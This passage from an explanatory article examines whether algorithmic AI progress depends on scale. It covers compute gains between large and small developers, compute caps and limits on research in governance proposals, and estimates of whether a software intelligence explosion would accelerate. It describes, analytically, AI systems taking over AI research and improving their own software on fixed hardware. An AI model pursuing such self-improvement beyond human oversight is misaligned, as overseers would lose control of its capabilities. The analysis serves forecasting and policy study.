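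|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 1.33 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 3,200x |
| 10^25 | 0.84 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 47,000x |

The larger developer's compute gain is about 15 times the smaller one's, and its reducible loss falls by 51%, compared with 42% for the smaller developer. But the smaller developer's loss falls by more nats, which narrows the gap between their losses from 0.49 to 0.37 nats. The switch favours the larger developer if usefulness depends on the logarithm of effective compute, as Whitfill and colleagues' model of time horizon implies, but it would favour the smaller one if usefulness were proportional to the reduction in loss.

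Both developers made this switch years ago. Future improvements would widen the gap in compute gains only if they also have steeper slopes. Improvements whose gains shrink with scale would help small developers more than large ones.

DeepSeek-V3 shows that a developer with less compute can benefit from methods that work best at scale. Its final training run took 2.8 million GPU hours, compared with 30.8 million for Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained on more powerful chips. Josephson attributes much of this efficiency to compute-dependent advances such as mixture-of-experts layers. But DeepSeek is small only compared with the largest laboratories, and the 2.8 million GPU hours don't include its experiments.

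### Limits on research and limits on compute

Some policy proposals would slow algorithmic research while allowing training runs to keep growing. In *AI 2040*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, the largest runs grow from 10^26 FLOP to 10^32 by 2035 while algorithmic progress slows. Tillman doubts that such a policy could work if the most important improvements are scale-dependent, because larger runs make those improvements easier to notice. He argues that if nobody had invented the transformer before 2026, even a badly built one would now outperform an LSTM so clearly that someone would soon find it.

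If a new method's exponent differed from its rivals' by as much as the transformer's differs from the LSTM's, its gain would grow about 200-fold over that millionfold increase in compute, from 10^26 to 10^32 FLOP. A method that looked equal to its rivals at the start of that range would be clearly better by the end. But somebody would still have to try it at close to 10^32 FLOP, and only a few developers could afford to. Regulators could monitor those developers more easily than thousands of small experiments. More compute would also not help reveal improvements whose gains stay constant or shrink with scale.

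If a policy caps training compute but leaves research alone, the cap becomes less effective as algorithms improve. A proposed international agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence would therefore restrict algorithmic research as well as cap training runs at 10^24 FLOP, on the grounds that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run at the cap five years from now would match a present-day run of about 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP. If algorithms improved at fixed compute by only 1.17x a year, it would match a present-day run of 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, and there would be much less need to restrict research.

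Tillman makes this argument using an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' results. From 2017 to 2025, the estimated gain was 21,400x with growing compute, doubling about every 7 months, but only 155x at a fixed 10^18 FLOP, doubling about every 13 months. Almost all of the 155x came from the switch to transformers, so other progress at fixed compute was even slower.

However, these figures describe pretraining loss, while regulators care about what a model can do. The comparison between gpt-oss-20b and GPT-3 suggests that capability at fixed compute has improved by 2x to 5x a year. At that rate, a cap would weaken almost as fast as the proposal assumes, or faster. A developer under the cap could also train on the outputs of a stronger model. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 3% of its training compute.

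Barnett considers a different limit, which covers researchers' experiments as well as the final training run. He calculates that about half of the 36 innovations would still have been possible if either total operations had been capped at the compute used to train GPT-2 or hardware had been capped at eight H100 GPUs. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no operations because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, though some of these needed many GPUs for a short time. He concludes that limits on compute alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that US export controls would do little to slow it in rival states.

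This does not necessarily contradict Gundlach and colleagues, who measure the benefit from using ideas, whereas Barnett counts the ideas that researchers could discover. For example, researchers could have discovered the transformer under either of Barnett's caps, but a developer restricted to small runs would have received only part of its benefit. Barnett also gives every innovation equal weight, so half of the innovations could account for much more or much less than half of the progress.

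The caps could become more restrictive over time. If the trends continue, in 2028 the median innovation that needs significant compute will take about 10^24 FLOP to develop, and the median hardware requirement will be about 1,000 H100s. Researchers facing a cap would probably run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones earlier, so the caps might block fewer innovations than these projections imply.

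### AI-run research on fixed hardware

The same uncertainty affects predictions of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and improve their own software faster and faster without additional hardware. Better software makes these systems more capable or lets more of them run on the same chips, which speeds up the next improvement.

In the model used by Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, progress accelerates only if r is above 1, where r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The paper gives a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r, with a median of 1.2, and about a 60% probability that progress would accelerate after AI takes over the research.

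Researchers estimate r by comparing past software progress with past research effort. If some of that progress came from larger training runs rather than research, the estimate is too high. Suppose an estimate of 1.2 is based on efficiency doubling every 7 months, but at fixed compute it would have doubled every 13 months. The corrected r would be about 0.65, and progress would slow down instead of accelerating.

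Epoch AI also points to an error that makes estimates of r too low. Several estimates assume that software improves 3x a year, but the article's author now thinks about 10x is more likely once post-training is included. Since 10x is about twice 3x on a log scale, that change alone would raise r from 1.2 to 2.5. Both corrections together would give about 1.35, slightly above the original 1.2. This calculation assumes that the share of progress that depends on scale is the same in post-training as in pretraining, but nobody has measured that share for post-training.

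Tillman concludes that scale dependence can support either side of the debate. It lowers the estimate of past progress at fixed compute, which makes an explosion less likely if the future resembles the past. But it also weakens the reason to expect that resemblance. If each level of compute makes a different set of improvements useful, researchers at 10^32 FLOP may find many that were worthless at 10^27. If an explosion began after such an increase in compute, there could be far more improvements left to find than the historical record suggests.

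Suppose researchers limited to 10^26 FLOP found a method whose exponent exceeded the transformer's by the same ratio as the transformer's exceeds the LSTM's. If the new method and the transformer performed equally at 10^20 FLOP, switching to the new method would immediately increase effective compute by about 200x on existing hardware. The gain would stay at 200x until compute grew again or the researchers found something else. Sustained acceleration would require a series of such discoveries, each arriving sooner than the last.

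Epoch AI's author expects improvements that avoid the bottleneck to be hard to find, since human researchers have found so few, but accepts that much more capable AI researchers might do better. Better data could also avoid the bottleneck. For example, AI systems might build better reinforcement learning environments without needing larger training runs. The author now considers an explosion less likely than before, and puts the probability of something as extreme as a 100,000-fold improvement in software within a year at about 15%.
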